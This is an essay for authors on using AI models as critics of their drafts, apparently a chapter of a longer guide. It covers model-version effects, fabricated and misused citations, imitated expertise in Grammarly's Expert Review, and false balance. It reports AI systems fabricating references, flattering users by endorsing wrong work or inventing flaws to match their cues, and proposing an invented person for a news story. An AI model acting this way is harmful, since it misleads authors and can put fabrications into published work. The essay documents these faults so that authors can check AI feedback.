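Changing the model version can matter more than any of this. On 183 randomly chosen ICLR submissions, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 62%, and Opus 5.5, released that September, accepted 10%. The newer version reversed 95 of the older one's acceptances and none of its rejections. Gemini's acceptance rate fell similarly between versions, from 68% to 15% on 60 papers. By comparison, rerunning the same version on the sample of 24 papers changed the decision on one to five of them.

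Opus 5.5 seems to have found many more faults than the older Opus 4.6, rather than just judging the papers more harshly. After another model had put the reviews into a neutral format, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and those by Opus 4.6 listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol judged that the papers' text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's, so their precision seems to have been almost the same, although no human checked this.

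The two versions' rankings of the 57 papers agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.73. To find out whether a revision has improved a draft, an author should therefore have the same version review the old and new drafts under the same instructions. If Opus 4.6 rates the old draft highly and Opus 5.5 rates the new one poorly, the difference may be due to the change of version rather than the revision.

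### Neutral requests, hidden authors and second opinions

The easiest precaution is to turn off the chatbot's memory before asking for criticism. Experiments by Liang and colleagues support this directly, since the Claude models rarely invented flaws without a note. Turning off memory won't remove ordinary mistakes, though. Without a note, Opus 4.7 still endorsed almost one in six wrong solutions.

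Neutral wording should also help because it doesn't reveal what the user hopes to hear, but it is hard to achieve. Guo asked for scores that were neither inflated nor deflated, and the models still became harsher, perhaps because Guo mentioned in the same sentence that most papers fail. "What are the main faults, if any?" is probably safer than "Is this ready to submit?" or "Tear this apart".

Hiding who wrote the draft removes another cue. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite evidence that an author's affiliation, seniority and publication history can bias AI reviewers. But leaving out the name isn't always enough. Opus 5.5 was given only the titles of 60 ICLR submissions that had already been accepted, rejected or withdrawn. It named a first author for 27 and was right every time. It recognised only two of 30 papers still under review, so hiding the name should work better for a new draft.

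It is less clear that recognition changes the verdict. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it reported recognising, compared with about five expected from its record on similar papers. But it also reported recognising 19 papers that first appeared online months after its release. Its reported recognition may therefore sometimes have reflected a favourable judgement of a paper rather than caused it. Opus 5.5 accepted papers at the expected rate when it reported recognising them.

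An author can also ask about the draft twice, once as the proud writer and once as a sceptical reader. If a criticism appears only in the answer to the sceptic, the author should check it against the draft before acting on it. It is better to ask the same narrow question both times, such as whether the essay's conclusion depends on a comparison with other schools, because a general request for praise or blame will produce whichever the user asked for. Even then, the model can give the same answer both times and still be wrong.

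Asking other models for criticism adds only limited independence. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 conference submissions. Eight models together scored papers only about as well as two or three human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Mueller tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. The models' pooled criticisms still missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

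## Fabricated and misused sources

Suppose a model tells the teacher, "You ignore Pellow and Strand (2019), who found that marks fall back after one term." This could be a serious criticism, because it means the rise in marks may not last. Pellow and Strand are fictional, but the teacher can't tell that from the wording.

One possible problem with the source is that the study doesn't exist. A cautious teacher may spend an evening looking for it, while a less cautious one may add it to the bibliography to address the criticism, which introduces a new fault into the essay.

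The AI may also cite a real study under the wrong names and year, when Pellow and Okafor actually published it in 2016. The criticism may still be right, but a teacher who searches for the wrong names may find nothing and dismiss the criticism.

A misused source is a real work that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. For example, a study cited for a claim about marks may have measured attendance instead. The error is easy to miss because the citation details may be correct, and a quick search confirms that the study exists.

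Finally, the model may describe the study accurately, but the study may have come out a month after the teacher finished the essay. It is then unfair to tell the teacher "You ignore" the study, though the teacher can still use it in a revision. The date matters more when a reviewer cites later work to argue that a paper found nothing new. King and Worthington note that Claude's training data may include work newer than the manuscripts it reviewed, some of which dated from 2019. A model with web search could also find newer work.

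A bad source doesn't always make a criticism wrong. If the model had written "the essay needs a comparison with other schools (Pellow and Strand, 2019)", the criticism would hold whether or not the study existed, because the essay lacks that comparison. But without the study, the teacher has no reason to accept the claim that marks fall back after a term.

### How a model composes a reference

A reference has a predictable form: surnames, a year, a title in the style of the field, a journal, and perhaps a digital object identifier (DOI), a code that leads to the publisher's page. A model can therefore write one without having memorized any particular work. After "You ignore the finding of", a surname is likely, then a second surname or a year. If the training text cited a work thousands of times, the most likely continuation is usually the real reference. If it cited the work only once or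 twice, the model may combine common surnames, phrases from the field and a well-known journal into a reference that looks as well formatted as a real one.

Models' mistakes fit this explanation. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined references that named a real paper with a working identifier. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had usually given the correct first author and invented the others. That makes sense, because short citations often give only the first author's name, so it appears far more often in the training text. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

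Models also fabricate more references on subjects that probably appear less in their training data. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, cites a study in which GPT-4o, now an old model, fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. All ten models that Naser tested fabricated more when asked for "recent and influential" works (74.1% overall) than for "seminal and foundational" ones (55.0%). Both figures must come from only part of the experiment, since the rate across all the references was about 42%. But the higher rate for recent works matters to authors because they are more likely to have missed a recent study than a classic one.

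### How often models guess

A model that can't recall a suitable work could say so, but models differ greatly in how often they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with 3,000 factual questions, which models answer without tools, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes. The firm calls its measure the "hallucination rate", but it is really a rate of guessing:

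guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
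| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

The 59% counts only questions that GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that most of the model's answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, or about 1,740. Of the other 1,260, it guessed wrongly on about 140 and declined the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than Carbon did, so it gave wrong answers to at most about a quarter of the questions.

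Still, the guessing rate is the relevant figure when a critic needs an obscure source. When it doesn't know of one, GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely to guess than to decline, while both Gemini models usually decline. This is only indirect evidence about references, since the questions were about facts and a model might be more or less careful with citations.

### A test of 26 models without web search

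In a September 2026 study, Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply the missing reference in full. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and had no web search. The researchers searched four databases for each title the models gave and checked possible matches by hand.

The researchers couldn't find the paper named in 55.4% of the 24,518 responses. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. For the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of those models' responses were correct in every detail the researchers checked.

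Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests, saying that it couldn't supply reliable information. It fabricated a larger share of the references that it did supply:

10.2 ÷ (100 − 52.1) = 21.3%

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13.0%. A reference from Opus 4.8 was therefore more likely to be fake than one from Sonnet 4.5, although Opus 4.8 produced fewer fakes overall. Declining is better than inventing a paper, but a model that often declines isn't necessarily reliable when it does answer.

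Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness, which was getting details wrong when it cited real papers. It named a real paper and gave a working identifier in 76.6% of its responses, about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 (77.6%). But only 19.9% of its responses were correct in every detail, compared with 54.6% for Opus 4.6, the best result of any model. An author can tolerate some invented co-authors when only trying to find the study, but not when copying the reference into a bibliography.

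The test was harder than ordinary use in one respect, because for 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference was itself a fabrication that Topaz and colleagues had found in a published paper. Some of these passages may have no real paper that fits them, in which case the best answer would be to decline to give a reference. When models invented references for these passages, they almost never repeated the published fake, which suggests that they were composing new references rather than recalling ones they had seen.

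Early chatbots fabricated references too. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. Naser reports that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references, compared with 18% for the newer GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 figure is almost the same as the average that Topaz and colleagues found three years later, but this doesn't mean there had been no progress, because the tasks were different and the later average includes several very small models.

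Newer models don't always fabricate less, though. In Naser's tests of ten models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest fabrication rate, at 56.8%, compared with 48.8% for the older Haiku 3.5. GPT-5 mini had the lowest, at 11.4%.

### What web search fixes

A model with web search can look for a work instead of composing a reference from memory. This prevents many fabrications, but the model can still misreport what it finds.

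Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked models difficult questions and required a citation for every factual claim. They checked separately whether each citation gave the right details of a real work and whether that work supported the claim. For example, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions for testing AI, but wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

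Search helped much more with the references than with the claims. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives the error rates for Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions:

| Type of error | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| The reference is wrong | 38.6% | 7% |
| The source doesn't support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% |

These errors can overlap, since a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Even if every claim with a bad reference was also counted as unsupported, 22.5% of the claims cited a real work that didn't support them. With search, misused sources were therefore at least three times as common as bad references.

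The exact figures are uncertain. A judge model checked whether the claims were supported, and its verdicts matched those of two human annotators for 87.9% of the claims in a sample. Half of the research questions came from papers with few citations, which made them harder than many questions an author would ask. Opus 4.5 is also several generations old.

Links can also fail. In April 2026, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch) tested ten systems, most of them with built-in search and all now well out of date. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links didn't open. Between 3% and 13% of each system's links also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and had probably never existed.

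About 10.7% of the links from "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report, had probably never existed, compared with 4.8% for simpler search systems. The higher rate was mainly due to Google's agent, at 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the simpler systems, so a long search process doesn't have to produce more fake links.

Bad links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tool that checks whether a link works, and each model reduced its confirmed dead links to less than 1%. The smaller GPT-5 nano used the tool but kept proposing links it had already flagged as bad. The tool also can't detect when a working link leads to a page that doesn't support the claim.

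AI systems with search can still get citation details wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search. The models were given the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for full bibliography entries. Only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy on individual details was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones.

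Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. That is probably part of the explanation, but search engines may also have trouble finding very new papers. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026, although its training data ended before either year. When the researchers fetched each paper's official record and had the models correct their entries against it, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

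### Fake references in published papers

Some fabricated references end up in the scientific literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint collections and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They estimated that these collections would gain 146,932 references to non-existent works in 2025.

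They didn't get this figure by identifying each fake. Some references to real works always fail to match a database, for example because of a misspelled title, so they took the rate from before ChatGPT as normal and counted only the excess:

estimated fakes = unmatched references − unmatched references expected at the old rate

The data ended in August 2025, and the total assumes the trend continued to the end of the year. By August, the estimated share of fake references was 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of mostly social science and law papers. These rates are far lower than in the tests of models, probably because authors find most of their references themselves and remove some of the fakes that models suggest.

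Most of the affected papers have only a few fake references among many real ones, which makes the fakes hard to notice. But in an earlier audit, Topaz and colleagues found a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

Human reviewers and editors seem to miss most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. An AI critic can therefore help by looking up every reference in a draft, provided it can search a database and doesn't rely on memory.

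Published fakes also make it harder to check whether a source exists. Google Scholar lists some works just because another paper cites them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that matched no real publication. An author who searches for a fake title may find an entry for it. The researchers treated some titles as real because several papers had cited them, so they may have missed fakes that were cited repeatedly.

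### Sources in AI critiques

Most of these tests asked models for references, but a critic can make many objections without citing anything. King and Worthington found no fabricated sources in their reviews from Claude Opus 4.8, though the same model fabricated 21.3% of the references it supplied in the test by Topaz and colleagues.

The tasks probably explain the difference. Topaz and colleagues asked for a specific missing reference with its authors and an identifier, so Opus 4.8 had to supply one or openly decline. When reviewing a manuscript, it could leave out any source it wasn't sure of, or cite works already in the manuscript's bibliography. In one of the two sets of reviews, it could also search the web, and it ran an average of 12.4 searches per review.

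Naser's experiment also suggests that it matters whether the prompt asks for references. When the prompts covered the same topics without mentioning references, the ten models gave 3,030 answers with no formal citations. But for these answers, a citation counted only if it had at least two of three features, such as an author and year in a recognisable format and the name of a journal. A criticism like "You ignore the finding of Pellow and Strand" wouldn't have counted. The result shows that models rarely write full references unasked, but they may still mention fictitious findings in passing.

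How much does a result of zero tell us? If an event hasn't occurred in *n* independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts its true rate below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. Each set of AI reviews covered 124 manuscripts, so for that set

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ 124 = 2.4%

This means fewer than about one in 40 of Opus 4.8's reviews would contain a fabricated source, if the manuscripts and instructions were similar. The limit doesn't apply to other models or other requests. Topaz and colleagues found an almost tenfold range between models on the same task. An author who asks "Which recent studies have I missed?" is asking for references, which makes the task more like the one in which Opus 4.8 did fabricate them.

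The finding also applies only to fabrication. King and Worthington checked factual accuracy by comparing each review with the manuscript, which would not show whether the review misreported another paper. The results from Fan and colleagues suggest that misreporting is more common than fabrication when a model has web search.

### How to check a source

The first step is to find out whether the work exists. An author can search for the exact title and, if the critic gave an identifier, check that it leads to a work with that title. The publisher's page or a copy of the work is good evidence, but a Google Scholar entry alone is not.

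A failed search doesn't prove that a work is fake. Naser had GPT-4.1 mini search the web for 75 references with no match in three databases, and it found that eight were real. The title may be slightly wrong, or the page may have moved, in which case the Wayback Machine may have a copy. If the author still can't find the source, they can ask the critic for a link. If it can't provide a working one, the author should treat any claim that depends on the source as unsupported.

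Asking several models, or one model several times, can also help identify fabricated sources. In Naser's tests, 95.6% of the works that at least three models cited were real, as were 88.9% of those that one model cited in at least two runs of the same prompt. But models are most likely to agree on famous works, so this test could reject an obscure study that the author needs. Agreement also provides no evidence that the work supports the claim.

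The next step is to compare the authors, year and journal with the publisher's record. Copying that record into the bibliography is safer than asking the model to correct its own version. This step also includes checking whether the work came out before the author finished the draft. Many papers appear as preprints first, so the author could have read the work before the journal's date.

The last and slowest step is to find the passage that is supposed to support the claim. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check just over 120 claims and their sources, which took around ten hours. An author with less time can start with the sources that a criticism depends on. It helps to ask the critic for the exact sentence, then search for it in the work itself and read the surrounding text. A search engine's preview is often not enough, because it may leave out a condition or exception given in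 a table or footnote.

Suppose Pellow and Strand's study turns out to be real, and the critic quotes the sentence "Gains were smaller after the first term." The teacher finds the sentence in the study, but smaller gains are still gains, so it doesn't support the claim that marks fall back after one term. It supports the milder criticism that the essay should say how long after the change the school measured the marks.

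## Imitated expertise

A model can also make a criticism look authoritative without citing anything. It can use a specialist's vocabulary, begin with "As an education economist", or put a real person's name beside its comment. The author still has to find out whether the criticism is based on any knowledge.

### Knowledge, manner and authority

Suppose three people comment on the teacher's essay about school hours. A retired exam official asks, "Didn't they make the exam easier that year?" The question is in plain English, but it comes from knowing the subject and may be the most damaging objection to the essay. A student who has skimmed a textbook complains that the essay "lacks a credible identification strategy", an economist's term for a study's failure to separate one cause from others. The student sounds like an economist but may know little about the field. A parent who begins "Speaking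 as a professor of education" claims an expert's authority, truthfully or not.

A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a given kind of expert or a named person. It changes a model's manner and the authority it claims, but only experiments can show whether it improves the answers.

Readers judge people by their manner because it usually works. Most people who write fluently about identification strategies have spent years studying them, and a reader who can't judge the argument can at least notice the fluency. How much this should count depends on how often people without the knowledge write the same way:

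odds after seeing the manner = odds before × (share of experts who write this way ÷ share of non-experts who do)

Suppose 90% of experts write in the specialist manner and 5% of non-experts do. Seeing that manner then raises the odds that a writer is an expert from even to 18 to 1, or about 95%. A model might use the same manner for 95% of its well-informed criticisms and 90% of its ill-informed ones. In that case, seeing it should raise the reader's confidence that a criticism is well informed only from 50% to about 51%.

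These numbers are invented, but there is good reason to expect a model's manner to vary this little. A field's stock phrases appear in thousands of papers, while a particular fact may appear in only one or two, so the phrases are much easier to learn. The form of a reference is easier to learn than its details for the same reason.

### A model among experienced debaters

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured manner and substance separately in formal debates. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model now long out of date, faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each, with one side supporting a motion and the other opposing it. Five raters read each debate without knowing who the debaters were, chose a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

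The model generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most points of substance, including evidence and originality. It won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

The model's manner was therefore better than its substance, at least compared with these humans. Its substance was still decent, since it matched experienced debaters. Its better presentation doesn't seem to have won it many debates, or it would have won more than about half.

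However, a skilled debater may not know the subject well. A specialist might have found errors that the debaters and raters missed, and a rater can give a high score for evidence without checking whether it's true.

### Grammarly's Expert Review

The writing assistant Grammarly attached real people's names to its criticism in a feature called Expert Review, launched for paying customers in August 2025. The investigative journalist Julia Angwin later sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, and her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes how the feature worked. When a customer submitted a draft, the tool displayed a message that it was finding experts to review it. It then displayed a message such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a summary of the expert's career. Short comments, such as "Sharpen the opening", appeared beside the text under the expert's name. Clicking on a comment opened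 a longer suggestion "inspired" by that person, and a button inserted sample wording into the draft.

The experts included Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the late feminist author bell hooks and less famous academics. None of them appears to have given permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026). Other companies' language models produced the suggestions, drawing on publicly available information. According to a disclaimer reproduced in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* (2026), the references to experts were "for informational purposes only" and implied no affiliation or endorsement.

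Much of the advice was bland. In early March 2026, the games scholar Kishonna Gray saw the tool review an essay on Black game studies that Grammarly had generated, and she was one of the experts it offered. The advice under her name was to be more precise about time, and the sample revision added "In the early 2000s". The accompanying explanation described Gray's work as situated, meaning that she connects Black players' experiences with what is happening around them, such as the Black Lives Matter movement. That is a fair description of her work, but adding a date to an essay doesn't make that kind of connection.

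The technology journalist Casey Newton had a similar experience with an imitation of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos. FlowingData's *grammarly pretends to provide expert reviews* (2026) quotes Newton as saying that the fake Carreyrou offered "only the most anodyne of advice".

Some of the advice was worse than bland. In *Why I'm suing Grammarly*, Julia Angwin (2026) describes a suggestion the tool made under her name for a news article about hospital websites that sent private health information to Facebook. It proposed replacing the first sentence with a story about an invented patient called Laura, who was booking an appointment for a chronic condition. The suggestion imitated news features, which often open with one person's story, but broke one of journalism's most basic rules, that the person must be real. A writer who trusted Angwin's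 name and accepted the suggestion would have put a fabrication into a news article.

These examples come from people who disliked the tool, including some of its unwilling experts, so they may not be typical. Nobody seems to have compared its advice with what the same experts would have written, or with what the same model wrote without a name. Bland advice can be right, and many openings do need sharpening, but almost any editor could say so about almost any draft, so Angwin's name added only authority to the comment. An author can test a persona by asking for comments on one draft from two very different experts. If the comments would still make sense with the names swapped, the author can ignore the names.

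John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that Grammarly used scholars' names to make AI feedback "feel more credible and domain-specific". Kaag isn't against chatbots that draw on a named expert. He made one about Thoreau's *Walden* for the company Rebind and recorded 30 hours of commentary for it. The words it attributes to him are quoted directly from that commentary.

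### The lawsuit

Angwin filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York on 11 March 2026. Superhuman announced the same day that it was withdrawing the feature, and says it did so before she filed. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised and promised to rethink the feature, but said the legal claims had no merit.

The suit relies mainly on the right of publicity, which bars companies from using people's names commercially without their consent. Angwin is suing on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the tool used without permission, at least hundreds of people by the complaint's estimate. A judge would have to approve the class before she could represent them all.

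Rothman (2026), in *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes*, thinks Angwin probably has a strong case and could improve it by adding claims such as false endorsement. Rothman, a law professor who specialises in the right of publicity, also thinks people should remain free to imitate a writer's style as long as nobody is confused about who wrote or endorsed the text. On this view, an AI critic may legally imitate Angwin's style as long as its advice isn't sold as hers.

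The case was apparently still undecided in early December 2026, with no reports of a ruling, dismissal or settlement. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) names John G. Koeltl as the judge and lists only coverage of the original filing. Any ruling would address the use of the names, not the quality of the advice.

### Does "You are an expert" help?

Authors often write persona prompts, such as "You are a leading economist of education. Review this essay." *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested expert personas on two standard benchmarks and found that they improved some kinds of answers and worsened others.

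The first benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Every version of the expert persona lowered the model's accuracy, and the shortest version lowered it the least. Accuracy fell in all four groups of subjects.

The other benchmark, MT-Bench, has questions in eight categories, and a judge model normally scores the written answers out of 10. A long expert persona raised scores in five categories: writing, roleplay, reasoning, science and technology (by 0.60), and extraction, or finding information in a text (by 0.65). It lowered scores in coding (by 0.65), the humanities (by 0.20) and mathematics (by 0.10). MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, so the smaller changes may well be due to chance.

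The paper's explanation is that a model learns facts during its first stage of training, when it predicts text, and learns to follow instructions later. A persona is another instruction, so it helps with tasks that depend on following instructions but can interfere with recalling facts.

Style can't affect a multiple-choice score, so personas did more than change the style. But style may explain part of the improvement in science and technology. Personas lowered accuracy on science questions with fixed answers but raised scores for written answers about science, which is what we'd expect if the judge model rewarded answers for sounding expert. The personas could also have made the explanations clearer, and we can't tell which from the scores. The effects also varied with the model and with where the persona appeared in the prompt.

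The study didn't test criticism of drafts, which involves several of these tasks at once. A persona might help a critic find the relevant passages, as it helped with extraction, but make the critic worse at remembering whether a method suits the data.

Telling a model what to check seems more promising than giving it a persona. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave critics detailed instructions for checking a paper's numbers and equations, Claude and Gemini found many more planted errors. An author can do something similar by replacing "You are a leading economist of education" with facts that such an economist would know, such as which data schools are allowed to release and what sample size is normal. The model may not know these facts, and the persona only tells it to act as though it does.

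### What particle physicists don't publish

Missing information of this kind caused the most common problem scientists reported in the study by Kim and colleagues. The study's main example is GPT-5.2's review of a paper from LHCb, an experiment at the particle-physics laboratory CERN.

Physicists count the particles they are looking for by fitting a curve that separates the signal from the background in their data. The curve in this paper combined a Gaussian, or bell curve, with two similar curves that have longer tails. The researchers took some of its parameters from simulated events and kept them fixed during the fit. GPT-5.2 pointed out that the paper's main result depended on these values, but the paper didn't list them or provide a file specifying the full statistical model. It concluded that outsiders couldn't reproduce the measurement "even in principle".

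The scientist who rated the criticism agreed that the paper left these details out, but called the comment irrelevant to this paper. CERN keeps the details internally, and authors aren't expected to release them except in special cases, such as when they have prepared data for theorists.

GPT-5.2 correctly noticed that the values were missing but misjudged what their absence meant. Leaving something out is a sign of carelessness only if similar papers include it. If no LHCb paper lists these values, their absence can't make this paper worse than the others, and the authors may not be free to publish them anyway. A critic who doesn't know this will treat an ordinary omission as a serious fault, and may also overlook the absence of something every specialist would expect.

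Such norms are probably hard for a model to learn, because papers describe what their authors did but seldom mention what the field has agreed to leave out. A new physicist can learn that from colleagues, whereas a model has to infer it from what is missing in thousands of papers.

Kim and colleagues try to reduce this problem in their review tool by having it check the severity of each criticism against the limitations the draft already admits. This should work when the authors have acknowledged a weakness, but it probably wouldn't have helped with the LHCb paper, because authors have little reason to list something as a limitation if nobody in their field expects it. The tool also lets authors challenge a criticism, which the model then defends or withdraws. A physicist could settle the matter quickly by explaining CERN's practice, though a sycophantic model might accept a bad excuse just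 as readily.

### When the outsider is right

A field's norms can be wrong. Small samples were normal in much of psychology for decades, and many of the findings later failed to replicate. An outsider who objected at the time would have been right, even if every specialist had called the objection naive.

The same could be true of GPT-5.2's demand. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the demand was reasonable by general standards of open science and would be legitimate in some other fields. CERN's practice makes it harder for outsiders to check the result, and the occasional releases for theorists show that publishing such material is sometimes possible. In the comment, the scientist explained what physicists normally do, but not why they should do it.

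The scientists dismissed some criticisms because their own field accepts the practice being criticized. Some of these criticisms may have identified bad habits that insiders no longer notice. The study can't show how many did, because it had no raters from outside the field.

When a critic objects to a norm that a draft follows, it helps to ask why the norm exists. A critic might tell a teacher to publish every pupil's exam marks so that readers can check the analysis. Schools have a good reason to keep marks private, which is to protect the pupils, and the teacher can give averages instead. The objection deserves more attention if the only reason for the norm is that nobody else bothers to do what the critic asks.

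Even a justified objection to a norm may be aimed at the wrong target. A single LHCb paper can't change CERN's publication policy, but it may be able to report how much its result changes when the fixed parameters are varied. A critic who knew the policy and disagreed with it could have asked for that. GPT-5.2 instead presented a field-wide practice as an oversight in this paper, which suggests that it didn't know about the policy.

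### Signs of real knowledge

Models have more than the manner of expertise. GPT-5.2 needed some knowledge of physics to criticize the LHCb paper, because it had to understand how the fixed parameters affected the result. However, it did not know the field's customs.

The scientists noticed such knowledge too, and praised the models' technical depth in the paper's own field. Kim and colleagues explain that this depth often meant recognising that a term or method has a specific technical implication the paper hadn't justified. Someone who had learned only how the term sounds in a sentence couldn't do this reliably.

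They also praised the models for inspecting source code. The models found programming errors, differences between the paper's method and the code, and cases of data leakage, where information from the test data gets into the data used to build a model and makes its results look better than they are. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the models' advantage to their diligence in doing laborious checks that human reviewers often skip. But to find a mismatch between an equation and a program, a critic also has to understand both.

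Technical knowledge of this kind is probably easier for a model to acquire than a field's customs, because textbooks and software manuals explain it in full. It is also easier for an author to verify. For example, the AI critic that made the molecular-simulation code fail quoted the line responsible and a warning from the software's documentation. The author could repeat the test without knowing whether the critic was an expert.

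A claim about what a field expects is harder to test, but an author can check it against several recent papers from the journal they hope to publish in. If a model's feedback includes the claim that no serious study omits a certain table, and four out of five of those papers omit it, the claim is wrong, though the table may still be worth adding.

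## False balance

A critic can misjudge a field's evidence as well as its customs. It might tell an author that experts are divided when nearly all of them agree. This is false balance, which means giving a weaker position more weight than its evidence or arguments warrant. The term comes from criticism of journalism, and researchers have studied how common false balance is in the news and how it affects readers.

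### Both sides in the news

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. Its random sample included 340 news articles about whether humans were contributing to the warming. It compared this coverage with reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body that assesses climate research and had concluded with growing confidence that humans were contributing.

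In 52.7% of the articles, the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that the warming was entirely natural got roughly equal attention. Another 35.3% presented both but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff consider closest to the science. Most coverage in 1988 and 1989 had emphasised the human contribution, but balance was common by 1990, after a small group of sceptics had become prominent. The newspapers became more even-handed while scientists were becoming more certain, so an evenly split article from 2002 was probably more misleading than one from 1990.

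Boykoff and Boykoff cite an earlier explanation that reporters who lack the time and expertise to check claims use balance as a substitute. A language model that can't consult the literature is in a similar position, because it can write "some researchers disagree" but can't check how many do.

The study also found that 78.2% of articles about how to respond to global warming gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent measures, but this is weaker evidence of false balance. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that the coverage of the science had serious problems, but objects that the study mixes up scientific findings with judgments about what people should do. Climate research can show that emissions warm the planet, but whether a government should make cuts compulsory also depends on costs and values.

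Balanced presentation can mislead people even when they have the exact numbers, as Koehler (2016) found in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* About 400 people each read a statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of economists agreed with it. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy standards. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. When the panel strongly agreed, these participants perceived less agreement and were less inclined to say there was enough to guide government policy. When the panel was divided, the comments made little difference.

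The effect was modest, and Koehler chose topics that few people have strong opinions about. But the percentages were on the same screen as the comments, so the participants had the information they needed to correct the impression.

A clear statement of the consensus can still help. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes research in which participants gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading such a statement. The two results are compatible, because a statement can reduce the distortion without removing it. An author who adds a weak opposing view to a draft should therefore keep that view short and say how weak it is.

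### Fairness, hedging and sycophancy

Being fair to opponents means describing their views accurately and judging them by the same standards as one's own. A writer who does this can still conclude that the opponents have almost no evidence.

Steelmanning means stating the strongest version of an objection. An author can do this in a few sentences and then explain why even that version fails. Steelmanning becomes false balance if the author leaves out the explanation or implies that the strongest version of a weak case is as good as the case against it.

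Hedging lowers the confidence of a claim, while false balance gives a rival view too much weight. "Later starts probably lengthen sleep" is hedged but not falsely balanced, because it doesn't mention a rival view. A claim can also be falsely balanced without a hedge, such as "researchers are evenly split" when most of them agree.

A sycophantic critic responds to what the user seems to want, while a falsely balanced critic might tell every user the same thing. If an author is committed to one side, the sycophantic critic would say the other side deserves no mention, and the falsely balanced one would ask for a chapter on it. The two faults coincide when the user holds the weaker view and the model avoids an argument by saying that both sides have a point.

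### Three forms in comments on drafts

The most direct form of false balance is asking an author to give a weak position as much space as a strong one. The request often starts from a reasonable point, since drafts can leave out opposing evidence, but it is a mistake to assume that everything worth mentioning deserves half the space.

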